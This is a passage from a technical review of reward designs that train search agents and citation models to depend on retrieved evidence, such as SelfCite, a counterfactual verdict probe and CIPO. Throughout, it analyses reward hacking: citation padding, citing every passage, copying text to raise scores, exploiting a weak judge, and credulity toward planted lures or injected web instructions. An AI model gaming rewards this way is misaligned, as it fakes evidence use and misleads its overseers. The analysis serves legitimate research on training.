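| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Preference training barely changed answer correctness, which went from 69.6 to 69.8. Both halves of the reward contributed. On HotpotQA, F1 was 64.1 for the original model, 66.6 when the program chose citations by the drop alone, 67.0 by the hold alone and 68.8 by the sum. Always choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, because it raised recall but lowered precision.

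The incentive to cite more caused problems in preference training. The best-of-N citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could learn to write longer citations without choosing better ones. In a first attempt, the average citation grew to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the original model's score. Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the worse response in each pair until it cited as many as the better one. This removed length as a clue, and F1 rose to 71.5. But when they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations averaged 195.2 tokens and F1 was 64.4. They suspect that the model drifted away from its training data and overfitted to biases in the pairs.

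Chuang and colleagues want a citation to point to the text the model used, not just any text that agrees with its statement. But GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences support the statement. So the 5.3-point gain is evidence that rewarding use can improve how well citations support statements, but it doesn't measure how much more often they point to text the model used.

The reward also has little effect on a statement that came from memory. Suppose the model already knew that Marlow was born in Kelby. Removing P7 might lower the statement's log-probability only from −2.0 to −2.2, and keeping only P7 might give −2.1, for a reward of 0.1. If citing P5 earned −0.2, best-of-N sampling would still pick P7 and keep the statement. The candidates are all citations for the same statement, so the reward never compares a statement that depends on the document with one that does not. A designer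 could treat a very low best score as a warning that no source mattered, but Chuang and colleagues do not.

SelfCite also starts from a document supplied in advance. A search agent chooses what to read next based on what it has just read, and by the time it writes its final sentence, it may have relied on or ignored a passage for several turns.

### Probing the agent's verdict

Ma and colleagues test the agent during the search. Their evidence-sensitive reward, R_pt, starts from the "yes" or "no" verdict that the agent gives on each set of tool results, and measures how the probability of "yes" changes when a program tampers with those results. It works as follows:

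1. The program picks a step at random from those that passed the checks on citation format and retrieval.
2. It records q, the probability that the agent gave to "yes" after reading the real results.
3. If the agent's verdict was "yes", the program replaces the text of every passage it cited with snippets on unrelated topics. If the verdict was "no", the program picks one of the returned passages at random and replaces its text with a snippet that seems relevant to the query. Qwen3-8B writes this snippet, which Ma and colleagues call a "semantic lure", and it need not be true.
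4. The program computes q′, the probability of "yes" after the altered results.
5. The reward is q − q′ if the verdict was "yes", and q′ − q if it was "no".

An agent that relies on the passages it cited should lose confidence when those passages are replaced with text about something else. An agent that rejected a set of results as irrelevant should become less likely to reject them when something relevant is added. In both cases the reward is positive if the probability moves in the expected direction and negative if it moves the other way.

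The number of steps that the program tests in a rollout is a budget, B:

B = min(T − 1, B_max, number of steps that passed the citation checks)

T is the number of steps in the rollout, and B_max is a cap, which Ma and colleagues set to 1 in their main experiments. If B is larger than 1, the reward is the average over the tested steps. With one test and five eligible steps, the program leaves four verdicts untested. The agent cannot predict which verdict the program will test, so its expected reward still depends on all five.

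The test takes little compute because the agent does not write anything new. A language model's internal results for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so the program can save the results for everything before the altered response and reuse them. If 6,000 tokens precede a 1,500-token tool response, for example, the program processes only about 1,500 tokens again instead of all 7,500. It also doesn't have to recompute the original probability q, which it saved during the rollout. A lure requires an additional call to the model that writes it.

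### Scoring rollouts A and B

Suppose the program tests the step where each agent received P7. Both agents wrote "yes", cited P7, and gave "yes" a probability of 0.92. The program replaces P7 with a snippet about the rules of water polo. The numbers here are invented.

| Rollout | q | q′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, then answered | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| B: remembered, then confirmed | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

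This is the first reward on which A scores higher than B. R_pt makes up a third of the total, so the gap of 0.73 becomes about 0.24 in the final reward. In a GRPO group with four rollouts like A and four like B, and no other differences, each A would get an advantage of +1 and each B −1.

The test also fixes a weakness of the cite reward, which gives an agent full reward for running a pointless search and dismissing the results. If an agent writes "no" whatever it reads, a lure might raise its probability of writing "yes" from 0.03 to 0.05, for a reward of 0.02. If an agent rejects bad results after reading them, the lure might raise that probability from 0.05 to 0.80, for a reward of 0.75. An agent that always writes "yes" earns nothing.

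The reward teaches the agent less directly than the table suggests. The altered results are not part of any rollout, so training never corrects the agent's verdict on a corrupted passage. It reinforces what the agent wrote in rollouts whose verdict happened to be sensitive to the altered results, including the earlier queries and reasoning. The agent may become a more careful reader, or it may learn to write narrow queries whose results are so plainly relevant that any replacement looks worse. Both possibilities follow from how GRPO works, and Ma and colleagues do not separate the two effects.

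### What happened when they changed the budget

Ma and colleagues trained two more versions of their agent, one with a budget of two tests per rollout (B = 2) and one with no evidence-sensitive reward. They report the results only as training curves, without numbers. They write that the run with B = 2 was more stable and performed better at the end than the run with B = 1, and they conclude that the reward teaches the model to rely on "genuinely supportive information". They do not discuss the run without the reward, although it would show what the reward adds.

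The improvement from B = 1 to B = 2 could come from a less noisy reward. Suppose a rollout has one step that would score 0.77 and another that would score 0.04. With one test, the reward is one score or the other by chance, so identical rollouts can get very different rewards. With two tests, the reward is always the average of the two scores, 0.405. A less noisy reward is easier to learn from regardless of what it measures, so the result is only weak evidence that the agent came to depend on what it read. The curves also measure performance, which can rise without any change in how the agent uses evidence.

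The clearest effect they describe came from removing another part of the reward, a judge's score for how well the cited passages support the final answer. Without that score, training became highly unstable and often collapsed in its later stages.

### An agent can change its verdict and keep its answer

The test looks at a single word. An agent that marks a result as unhelpful can still go on to give the answer it had in mind all along, and the test ends before that point. In the invented example, rollout B barely changed its verdict when P7 became a text about water polo. But an agent that remembers Kelby has no reason to call such a text helpful. It could just as well behave like this:

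| Rollout | q | q′ | Reward | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 | no longer "Kelby", or another search |
| B, if it only notices the topic | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 | still "Kelby" |

The two rollouts then earn the same reward again, and the agent's conclusion still rests on memory. A remembering agent may look more like the first version of B or the second, depending on how closely it reads before it writes its verdict. Ma and colleagues do not measure this, but many agents can probably tell whether a passage is on topic while paying little attention to what it says.

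A subtler alteration would not help, because the verdict records only whether a passage is helpful. The most telling change to P7 would be to replace only "Kelby" with "Tarnby", since an agent that reads the passage should then answer "Tarnby". But the passage is as helpful as before, so a good verdict stays at "yes" and the reward is close to zero. The test can therefore use only changes that make a passage useless, and an agent can notice those with the least reading.

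Ma and colleagues partly address this problem in two ways. First, they score how well the cited passages support the final answer. This ties the answer to the evidence, but rollout B still passes because P7 does support "Kelby". Second, in their example with the word "content", the trained agent's reasoning changed along with its verdict. But this is only one example, and the alteration closely resembles the kind the agent saw in training, when the program replaced cited text with useless text.

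*LOTAPO* (2026) applies the test to the answer. It deletes one search at a time, replacing the query and its results with a fixed marker, and measures how much less likely the correct answer becomes. Each search then gets credit according to how much it helped. But the measure concerns the reference answer, which the agent may never have given. The deletion also leaves the agent's later reasoning in place, so if that reasoning repeats a fact from the results, the search can look unimportant. A verdict given straight after the results avoids this problem, because the agent has not yet had a chance to copy anything from them.

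For each correct rollout, *Search-G1* (2026) considers whether the current agent needed to search and whether its answer relied on what it found. The agent gets credit for relying on the evidence only if it needed to search. Testing both directly would require running the agent again with searching disabled and again with the evidence deleted. To avoid these extra runs, the researchers train small predictors that estimate the results from the model's internal activations, and they refit the predictors as the agent changes. In their main comparisons, agents trained this way depended more strongly on the evidence and searched less, with competitive accuracy. Under Ma and colleagues' reward, by contrast, an agent can earn full credit for reacting to evidence on a question it could have answered without searching.

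### What to put in place of the evidence

A program that removes a passage also shortens the input, and the model may react to the length as well as to the missing content. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards each search for the information it adds, compared several replacements for the retrieved documents while keeping the rest of the training the same:

| Replacement for the documents | Average score after training |
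|---|---|
| Random documents, with a random summary | 0.430 |
| Random documents, with the original summary | 0.428 |
| The least relevant results for the same query | 0.414 |
| Nothing | 0.403 |

Deleting the evidence without replacing it did worst, mostly on questions that need several searches. The researchers attribute this to a length bias that builds up with each search. Ma and colleagues' choice to replace text instead of deleting it fits this result. Their use of unrelated text also fits, since the least relevant results for the same query still overlapped with the topic and gave a weaker contrast. The scores show which replacement trained the agent to answer better, but an easy contrast can improve answers without forcing the agent to read closely.

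The lure raises a different problem, because after a "no" the agent is rewarded for becoming more likely to accept a passage that a language model made up. Suppose the agent's first search returned a reliable biography that gives Marlow's birthplace as Kelby, and its second search returned nothing useful, so the agent wrote "no". The program replaces one of the second search's results with an invented snippet saying that Marlow was born in Tarnby. A careful agent might notice the contradiction and keep to its "no", with the probability of "yes" rising from 0.05 to 0.10, for a reward of 0.05. A credulous agent might go from 0.05 to 0.85, for a reward of 0.80. With these invented figures, training would favour the credulous agent.

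In defence of the design, "helpful" need not mean "true", and an agent may reasonably mark a contradictory passage as relevant and then look for a third source. A single snippet is often impossible to check on its own, and an agent that dismissed every unfamiliar claim could not learn anything from a search. The harm the lures do therefore depends on what the agent does after it accepts one, and the test ends before that. Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool in one experiment to see whether it distracted the agent, but plausible false results would be a harder test, and a more realistic one for an agent that reads the open web.

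### When two passages give the same fact

A counterfactual test can miss evidence that the agent used if something else in the input supports the same answer. Suppose the second search returns both P7 and P8, a newspaper obituary that also gives Kelby. The agent draws its answer from P7 and cites only P7. When the program replaces P7, the results are still helpful because of P8, so the probability of "yes" might fall only from 0.92 to 0.85. The reward would be 0.07, hardly better than rollout B's, although the agent did what the designer wanted.

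The hold in SelfCite partly solves this problem. With P8 in the document, removing P7 might lower the log-probability of the statement only from −2.0 to −2.3, a drop of 0.3. P7 alone would still give −2.4, so the hold stays at −0.4 and the reward is −0.1. Citing P5, which does not support the statement, would score about −6.8 because its hold is so low. P7 therefore still earns a much higher reward than an irrelevant citation, even though their drops are nearly the same. Ma and colleagues' reward after a "yes" has no counterpart to the hold. Their lure is closer, because it tests whether one relevant passage is enough to change the verdict, but it applies only after a "no".

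Both rewards give the model a reason to cite P7 and P8 together. In SelfCite the reward for citing both would be around 7, compared with −0.1 for P7 alone. In Ma and colleagues' test, the program would replace both passages, so the verdict would collapse and the agent would earn something like 0.77. A reader might welcome the second source, but the same incentive applies to every passage the tool returned. In Ma and colleagues' experiments each call returned five passages. If an agent cited all five, the program would replace everything the agent had received, producing the largest possible contrast, and the agent would still earn the full cite reward. Chuang and colleagues met the same incentive in their preference training and had to remove it by hand, with a cap and pairs of equal length. Ma and colleagues' formula has no such correction, and they do not report how many passages the trained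 agent cites per step.

A designer could remove the incentive by replacing all the results at a step, so that the number of citations would not affect the test. But the test would then show only that the agent used something in the results, not that it used the passages it cited. Guo and colleagues accept this trade-off when they hide the retrieved text and score the agent's next step.

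## Hiding the evidence and re-scoring the agent's next step

In August 2026, Guo and colleagues published Contextual Information Policy Optimization (CIPO), a method whose reward is meant to discourage the prior-driven reasoning they describe. After each search, the program computes how likely the agent's next reasoning and query would have been if the agent could not have read the results. This requires no substitute passages.

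### Scoring the same text twice

Let E be the results of one search and h everything before them, meaning the question, the earlier turns and the query itself. Let a be the agent's next stretch of reasoning together with its next query, m tokens long in total. The model that produced the rollout scores a twice, with its weights frozen:

score = [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E hidden)] / m

Guo and colleagues call this the Evidence-Access Log-Likelihood Ratio (EALR). It is positive if seeing the results made the agent's step more likely, negative if it made the step less likely, and near zero if the agent would probably have written the same thing anyway. Dividing by m stops long steps from scoring higher just because they contain more tokens.

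In rollouts A and B, the first search returns P2, which names Edith Marlow as the bridge's designer. Agent A then writes that the designer was Marlow and searches for her birthplace. Agent B had already named Marlow before searching, so it writes that the results confirm this and searches for Marlow and Kelby. Suppose both steps are 20 tokens long. The log-probabilities in the table are invented.

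| Part of the step | A, results visible | A, results hidden | B, results visible | B, results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mention of "Edith Marlow" | −0.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | −9.9 | −11.9 | −9.9 | −10.9 |
| Total | −10.0 | −16.0 | −10.0 | −11.2 |

A's score is 6.0 / 20 = 0.30 and B's is 1.2 / 20 = 0.06. Most of A's score comes from one name. Repeating the name in A's query adds little, because the name is still in the reasoning just before the query. In B, the name is easy to predict without P2 because B's first turn contains it.

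The gap also depends on what the model remembers. The same model wrote both rollouts, so if it sometimes recalls Marlow from memory, it also assigns the name a fair probability when P2 is hidden. If that probability were 50%, A's score would fall to 0.13, although the agent read P2 just as carefully. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well such drops in likelihood distinguish claims taken from a model's passages from those taken from its memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the drop from removing one passage scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and the drop from removing the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751. Those tests used deletion on single claims, but CIPO relies on the same kind of drop.

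The EALR covers everything the agent writes next, whereas Ma and colleagues' probe covers a single verdict. The program computes the EALR after every search that the agent follows with another turn.

### Blocking attention instead of deleting text

A language model computes each token from the earlier ones using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. To hide the results, Guo and colleagues set the weights from the scored tokens to the result tokens to zero in every layer. The scored tokens can still attend to the earlier history and to one another. The results stay in the sequence, so its length, token positions and the agent's history are the same in both runs.

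Deleting the results would affect the text around them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes that removing tokens shifts the positions of the others and requires tokenizing the text again. Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. *ContextCite* (2024), a method that traces statements to sources by removing sentences, gives the example of a passage about John and Charlie, in which "He" comes to mean John once the sentence about Charlie is gone. Replacing the results adds new content, such as the lures Ma and colleagues invented. Blocking attention requires no replacement.

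*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows that hiding a token from every other position has the same effect as deleting it while keeping the other tokens' positions fixed. Guo and colleagues hide the search results only from the scored text, which should have nearly the same effect, because the text before the results cannot attend forward to them and the scored text follows almost immediately.

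However, a few formatting tokens may sit between the results and the agent's words, such as those marking the start of its turn. If the program doesn't block these tokens too, they can pass some of the results' content to the agent. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) describes this leak in a model that answers questions about images. Blocking only the answer position's attention to the question reduced accuracy from 0.588 to just 0.532, partly because the tokens in between already contained information from the question. A similar leak in CIPO would make the score too low for steps that depend on the evidence. Guo and colleagues do not discuss it.

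As in Ma and colleagues' probe, the agent does not have to write anything new. Its own model supplies the probabilities, so the reward needs no judge, no annotated passages and no reference answer. The remaining cost is one more scoring pass per training step. Guo and colleagues measured it on eight A100 processors, with 512 rollouts per step and at most five turns per rollout:

| Model | Seconds per step, GRPO | Seconds per step, CIPO | Increase |
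|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 223.6 | 244.1 | 9.17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 417.2 | 436.5 | 4.63% |

The extra pass takes about 20 seconds for both models. A larger model would normally take longer, and Guo and colleagues do not explain why this one doesn't. The lower percentage for the 7B model therefore may not mean that the relative overhead keeps falling as models grow.

### The reward for being moved

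A single step can score above or below zero. But averaged over all the steps the agent might have written after reading the results, the score without the division by m has an exact meaning. The agent writes step a with probability p(a | h, E), so the average is

mean = Σ p(a | h, E) · log [p(a | h, E) / p(a | h, E hidden)]

where the sum runs over every possible a. This is the definition of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if hiding the results would leave the agent's behaviour completely unchanged.

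Suppose the agent has only two next steps to choose from, searching for Marlow or searching for a ferry. It chooses Marlow 90% of the time when the results are visible and 20% of the time when they are hidden. A Marlow step then scores log(0.9 / 0.2) = 1.50 and a ferry step scores log(0.1 / 0.8) = −2.08, so the mean score is 0.9 × 1.50 − 0.1 × 2.08 = 1.15.

Now suppose the search engine returned a page about a ferry, which raised the agent's chance of asking about the ferry from 20% to 90%. The mean is again 1.15. The calculation does not use the question or its answer, so the agent earns as much for following an irrelevant page as a useful one. By the same reasoning, an agent that obeyed an instruction planted in a web page would score well, though nobody has tested this for CIPO. Guo and colleagues did find that a 3B model trained on the EALR alone relied on irrelevant evidence in 31.7%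 of rollouts, compared with 12.4% after training on answers alone. They add an outcome reward to counter this.

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which works with patient data, reports the same difficulty with an early version that rewarded any edit to the evidence that changed the model's answer. This gave the same reward for turning a right answer into a wrong one as for correcting a wrong one, and the two effects cancelled out, leaving no gain in accuracy. *CARE-3D* (2026), a method for agents that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, avoids this by measuring how much the evidence raises the likelihood of the correct answer. Misleading evidence then scores below zero, but the designer has to know the correct answer.

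Training can also increase a divergence too much. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained image-reading models to increase the KL divergence between their output with the full picture and with a corrupted one. This divergence has no upper limit, and when they gave it too much weight, a 3B model collapsed, with an average accuracy of 34.4%, compared with 47.9% under ordinary GRPO. Collapsed models tended to write unrelated words in the middle of their reasoning. Blacking out the whole picture made collapse more likely than masking part of it. Wang and colleagues say that blacking it out taught models to attend to the picture regardless of its content.

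CIPO hides all of the latest results, much like the blackout, but it uses the score as a fixed reward, whereas Wang and colleagues optimized the divergence directly. Guo and colleagues report no collapse in training curves that cover 80 steps, so the risk of collapse is inferred by analogy with the blackout.

The identity holds only for the score before the division by m. Steps differ in length, so the average score per token is not the divergence divided by any fixed number. An agent can therefore raise its score by leaving out words that do not depend on the results, though this is again an inference. If A dropped ten tokens that were equally likely in both runs, its score would double from 0.30 to 0.60.

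### How much of the rollout to score

Guo and colleagues tested their decision to score only the next step by training a second version of the 3B agent, whose score covered everything the agent wrote from the search to the end of the rollout. Its average F1 over the seven question sets was 0.342, compared with 0.456 for the standard version. The standard version did better on every set, by between 0.042 (2WikiMultiHopQA) and 0.150 (PopQA). The longer score was only slightly better than training on answers alone, which gave 0.336 in their experiments.

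They explain that later reasoning and search results interfere with the measurement, so the difference in likelihood can't be clearly attributed to one search. The longer score probably also shares LOTAPO's weakness, since A's later steps can take Marlow's name from its own earlier text. Suppose A writes another 100 tokens and hiding P2 lowers their total log-likelihood by only 1.0. If the longer score is also an average per token, A gets 7.0 / 120, or about 0.06, which is what B got for its next step.

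### Which text to hide

The second control addresses the worry about irrelevant text. Guo and colleagues trained four versions of the 3B agent with the same outcome reward and changed only what the program hid for the second scoring. They then classified the agents' rollouts to measure supportive use, the share whose reasoning depended on passages that support the reference answer, and irrelevant use, the share that relied on passages that do not help. Selectivity is higher when the agent depends more on supportive passages than on irrelevant ones.

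| Hidden text | Supportive use | Irrelevant use | Selectivity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the latest results (CIPO) | 55.2% | 10.6% | 66.7 | 0.456 |
| Supportive passages only | 62.5% | 14.2% | 60.2 | 0.448 |
| A random span of equal size | 35.0% | 34.5% | 2.1 | 0.382 |
| Non-supportive passages only | 28.4% | 45.3% | −20.5 | 0.345 |

The random-span result shows that the benefit does not come from arbitrary changes to the input. In the last version, the agent earned its evidence score only by reacting to unhelpful passages, and it learned to do so despite the outcome reward. An outcome reward therefore does not reliably correct an evidence score that rewards the wrong behavior.

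CIPO matched the version that hid only supportive passages, which needs someone to mark those passages in advance. Guo and colleagues conclude that CIPO teaches agents to use relevant evidence selectively, but they give no formula for selectivity, and the ranking of the top two versions depends on which formula is used. Subtracting irrelevant use from supportive use reverses their order, with 48.3 points for the version with marked passages and 44.6 for CIPO. Their F1 scores differ by only 0.008, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

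It is also surprising that CIPO produced less irrelevant use than a version that never rewards irrelevant use. The difference may be noise. Unmarked passages may also often repeat the supporting fact, so hiding only the marked ones leaves the agent's step nearly as likely as before and weakens the score.

### The final answer and the step that gets the credit

Guo and colleagues score only reasoning and search queries, so in the last turn the program scores the reasoning before the answer but not the answer itself. An agent could discuss P7 in that reasoning, get a good score, and then give an answer it already knew from memory. Scoring the answer as well would probably not help much, because the model could read "Kelby" in the reasoning just above it, even with P7 hidden. The agent's prompt also asks for a short answer without explanations, so CIPO does not train or test citations.

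In the paper's equations, the score for a set of results counts towards the turn that issued the search and the turns before it, although Guo and colleagues write that they want to credit the reasoning steps that use retrieved evidence. The step that uses the results belongs to the next turn, whose credit starts with the results of its own search. In rollout A, the 0.30 therefore makes the query about the bridge more likely, but not the sentence that takes Marlow's name from P2.

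Rewarding a search for returning something that changed what the agent did next is reasonable, but it teaches evidence use less directly than the paper's description suggests. An agent that reads carefully in every turn still benefits, because each careful turn gets credit for the next one, except the last turn, which gets none from the evidence score.

### Copied passages

A step that copies its search results should score very highly, because each copied word is almost certain once the copying has begun if the results are visible, but much harder to predict if they are hidden. Suppose the agent quotes 40 tokens from P7, with a total log-probability of −2 when P7 is visible and −82 when it is hidden. The score is 80 / 40 = 2.0, nearly seven times A's score for drawing the right conclusion from P2. Agent B could also quote P7 without letting it affect an answer it had already chosen, and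 the score would be just as high if the quoted text were irrelevant.

This is an inference from the formula. Guo and colleagues do not report how much text their agents copied or how long their reasoning became. The closest evidence comes from *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. Copied sentences almost always count as supported. Training a nine-billion-parameter model on this reward with GRPO raised the copied share of its answers from 38.8% to 72.8% and shortened them from 74 words to 14. A penalty on copying cut the copied share to 11.8%, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

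In that experiment, copying reduced the share of answers that contained the correct short answer from 45.5% to 27.6%. CIPO's outcome reward would penalize such a loss. But CIPO scores only reasoning and queries, where an agent can copy at length and still give a correct short answer, so the outcome reward may do little to discourage copying there. Quoting a relevant sentence before reasoning about it can be a good habit, though. Guo and colleagues could measure how much of the score comes from copied words by recomputing it without them.

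### A second source

Whether a corroborating source gets any credit depends on when the agent retrieves it. If the same search returns both P7 and the obituary P8, the program hides both, so the agent's next step becomes much less likely and the score stays high. CIPO therefore avoids the problem that Ma and colleagues' test has with this pair.

If P8 arrives one search later, the program hides only P8. P7 and the agent's own note that Marlow came from Kelby remain visible, so the model can still easily predict a sentence saying that the new source agrees. *ContextCite* has the same limitation. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found a similar effect in a benchmark that masks parts of a page to find the part an answer depends on, then discards ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once and 37% of those whose fact had a copy.

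By this reasoning, a later source that agrees should score close to B's 0.06. The third search in Jin and colleagues' fragrance example would score about the same. If the obituary gave Tarnby instead, the agent would probably write that its sources disagree and search again. That step would score well because it makes no sense without P8.

*EG-GRPO* (2026) deliberately creates the same preference by crediting each piece of evidence only the first time a search returns it, which discourages repeated searches for the same fact. CIPO has no such rule, but its score should have a similar effect. A designer who wants an agent to check important facts against a second source would have to reward that separately.

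## Combining evidence rewards with answer rewards

An agent can earn the full outcome reward without reading anything, and an evidence reward such as the EALR does not depend on whether the answer is right. Guo and colleagues trained agents on the outcome reward alone, on the EALR alone and on both to find out what each contributes. They measured supportive and irrelevant use the same way as when they varied the hidden text.

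| Model | Reward | Supportive use | Irrelevant use | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Outcome only | 18.6% | 12.4% | 0.336 |
| 3B | Evidence only | 43.8% | 31.7% | 0.393 |
| 3B | Both | 55.2% | 10.6% | 0.456 |
| 7B | Outcome only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| 7B | Evidence only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| 7B | Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

With the evidence reward alone, supportive and irrelevant use both more than doubled, growing at 3B by factors of about 2.4 and 2.6. The agent reacted more to whatever it read but was no better at telling good passages from bad ones. Adding the outcome reward cut irrelevant use by about two-thirds and raised supportive use by a further 11 to 12 points. This is expected from how GRPO compares rollouts. An agent that follows a page about a ferry usually ends with a wrong answer, while one that follows P2 more often ends with the right one. The outcome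 reward therefore favours following P2, whereas the evidence reward treats both reactions alike.

The F1 gain from the evidence reward alone is less certain than it appears in the table. The outcome-only F1 scores match those Guo and colleagues list for a Search-R1 baseline on every question set. When they compared training algorithms, their 7B agent trained with plain GRPO scored 0.429, and their efficiency figures imply about 0.407 for the 3B agent. Compared with those baselines, the evidence reward alone scores about the same at 7B (0.430) and lower at 3B (0.393). Combining the evidence and answer rewards still gains about 0.075 at 7B and 0.049 at 3B.

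### A weight that moves with accuracy

Ma and colleagues combine their rewards by averaging three scores for each rollout:

R = (R_cite + R_pt + R_a) / 3

R_cite is the cite reward, R_pt is the evidence-sensitive reward from the altered passages, and R_a is a score for the final answer. A rollout with an invalid format gets −1 instead of the average.

The answer score is a mixture of two scores between 0 and 1, support and correctness. Support measures how well the cited passages back the answer, and is 0 if the agent never searched or none of its steps passed the citation checks. Correctness compares the answer with the reference.

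R_a = α · support + (1 − α) · correctness

Right answers are scarce early in training, so correctness gives the algorithm few differences to learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore put more weight on support at first and shift it towards correctness as the agent improves. To decide how far to shift, the program keeps a running average c of the agent's correctness and updates it after each batch:

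c = β · (previous c) + (1 − β) · (mean correctness in this batch)

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c)))

The second formula is a logistic gate, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as c rises. It equals one half at the threshold c = τ, and κ sets how steeply it falls.

Ma and colleagues do not give values for β, κ and τ, so the example below assumes 0.9, 10 and 0.5. Their results suggest a plausible range for c. On test questions from the two training datasets, the judge scored the agent 45.5 and 41.9 out of 100 before reinforcement learning, and 67.2 and 78.0 after it. On a scale of 0 to 1, the averages are about 0.44 before and 0.73 after.

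- Early in training, suppose c was 0.43 and the new batch averages 0.53. The new c is 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.44, and α is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65.
- Late in training, suppose c was 0.72 and the new batch averages 0.82. The new c is 0.73, and α is 1 / (1 + e^2.3), or about 0.09.

The answer scores at these two points are:

| Final answer | R_a early | R_a late |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the citations support it | 1 | 1 |
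| Wrong, but the citations support it | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Right, but the citations do not support it | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, a wrong answer with good citations earns nearly twice as much reward as a right answer with bad ones. By contrast, C-GRPO gives wrong answers no credit for their citations.

The gate depends on accuracy, not on the number of training steps, so if the questions are too hard for c to reach τ, support keeps more than half the weight for the whole run. The support score comes from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where a trained agent learned to exploit it. Moving weight away from support reduces the risk of exploitation later in training, but only if accuracy rises.

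When the reward was a fixed average of support and correctness, the agent learned more slowly at first and levelled off at a lower score. Ma and colleagues show this only in training curves, so the size of the difference is unclear.

### The total reward for rollouts A and B

Rollouts A and B both answer "Kelby" and cite P2 and P7, so each gets 1 for R_cite and 1 for R_a, whatever the value of α. Only the altered-passage test gives them different scores. If A scores 0.77 on that test and B scores 0.04 (both numbers are invented), A's total reward is (1 + 0.77 + 1) / 3 = 0.92 and B's is (1 + 0.04 + 1) / 3 = 0.68.

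To compare this gap of 0.24 with the effect of a wrong answer, suppose the collection also contains a passage that mistakenly gives Marlow's birthplace as Tarnby. In rollout E, the agent reads that passage, answers "Tarnby" because of it and cites it. In rollout F, the agent misremembers the birthplace as Tarnby, then finds the same passage and cites it. Both answers are wrong, but the cited passage supports them.

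| Rollout | R_pt | Total early (α = 0.65) | Total late (α = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, right | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| B: remembered, right | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| E: read, wrong | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| F: remembered, wrong | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

In a GRPO group with two of each, the early advantages are +1.34 for A, −0.46 for B, +0.46 for E and −1.34 for F. The update would make the agent less likely to answer correctly from memory (B) and more likely to reach a wrong answer by reading (E). Late in training, B's advantage is +0.15 and E's is −0.15, so the update slightly favors the right answer.

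The gap in evidence use therefore matters a great deal if the test separates the rollouts this clearly. E beats B when the difference in R_pt exceeds 1 − α. With a difference of 0.73, E wins while α is above 0.27, which under the assumed settings lasts until c reaches about 0.60. But if the difference is only 0.2, E never beats B in this range of accuracy, and late in training the evidence reward mainly breaks ties between equally correct answers. The difference is zero if B changes its verdict merely because the replacement passage is off topic.

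Format failures can also obscure the gap between A and B. In a group of four rollouts like A and four like B, the advantages are +1 and −1. If one B rollout gets a reward of −1 for a formatting error, the group's standard deviation rises from 0.12 to 0.61. The advantages become +0.54 for A, +0.14 for the remaining B rollouts and −2.60 for the malformed one. The update now reinforces the remaining B rollouts too, because nearly all the spread in the group comes from the error.

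### Normalising each reward separately

Guo and colleagues avoid this particular problem by normalising the evidence and outcome rewards separately. For each question, the program takes the EALR scores from all the rollouts in the group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It does the same for the outcome rewards. It then gives each turn its own advantage by adding up the normalised rewards from that turn to the end:

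advantage of turn t = sum over j from t to T of γ^(j − t) · (normalised reward of turn j)

T is the rollout's last turn, which receives the outcome reward, and the earlier turns receive the EALR scores. Guo and colleagues set the discount γ to 1, so later rewards don't count for less.

Suppose A, B, E and F each search twice and then answer. A and E score 0.30 after each search, and B and F score 0.06. The mean is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the scores normalise to +1 and −1. Two answers are right and two are wrong, so the outcomes also normalise to +1 and −1.

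| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, right | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B: remembered, right | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| E: read, wrong | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| F: remembered, wrong | −3 | −2 | −1 |

In the final turn only the answer counts, so A and B get the same advantage. In the first turn two evidence scores are added to one outcome, and E again beats B. With the five-turn limit, the first turn can have four evidence scores against one outcome. The method has no weight for adjusting this balance and, unlike Ma and colleagues' gate, does not change during training. Real EALR scores vary from turn to turn and partly cancel when added, so the outcome probably counts for more than in this example. The low rates of irrelevant use in Guo and colleagues' experiments suggest that the outcome counts for enough.

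Subtracting the mean also reduces the incentive to search needlessly. Before the division by length, the EALR is positive on average, so an agent rewarded with the raw score could increase its reward just by searching again. After normalisation, an extra search helps only if its score is above the group's average.

Normalising the rewards separately also lets the agent learn from groups whose answers are all correct. The answer rewards are then equal and contribute nothing, but the evidence scores still favour A over B. If all the answers are wrong, though, the agent again learns only from the evidence reward, as it did in the training runs that raised irrelevant use to around 30%.

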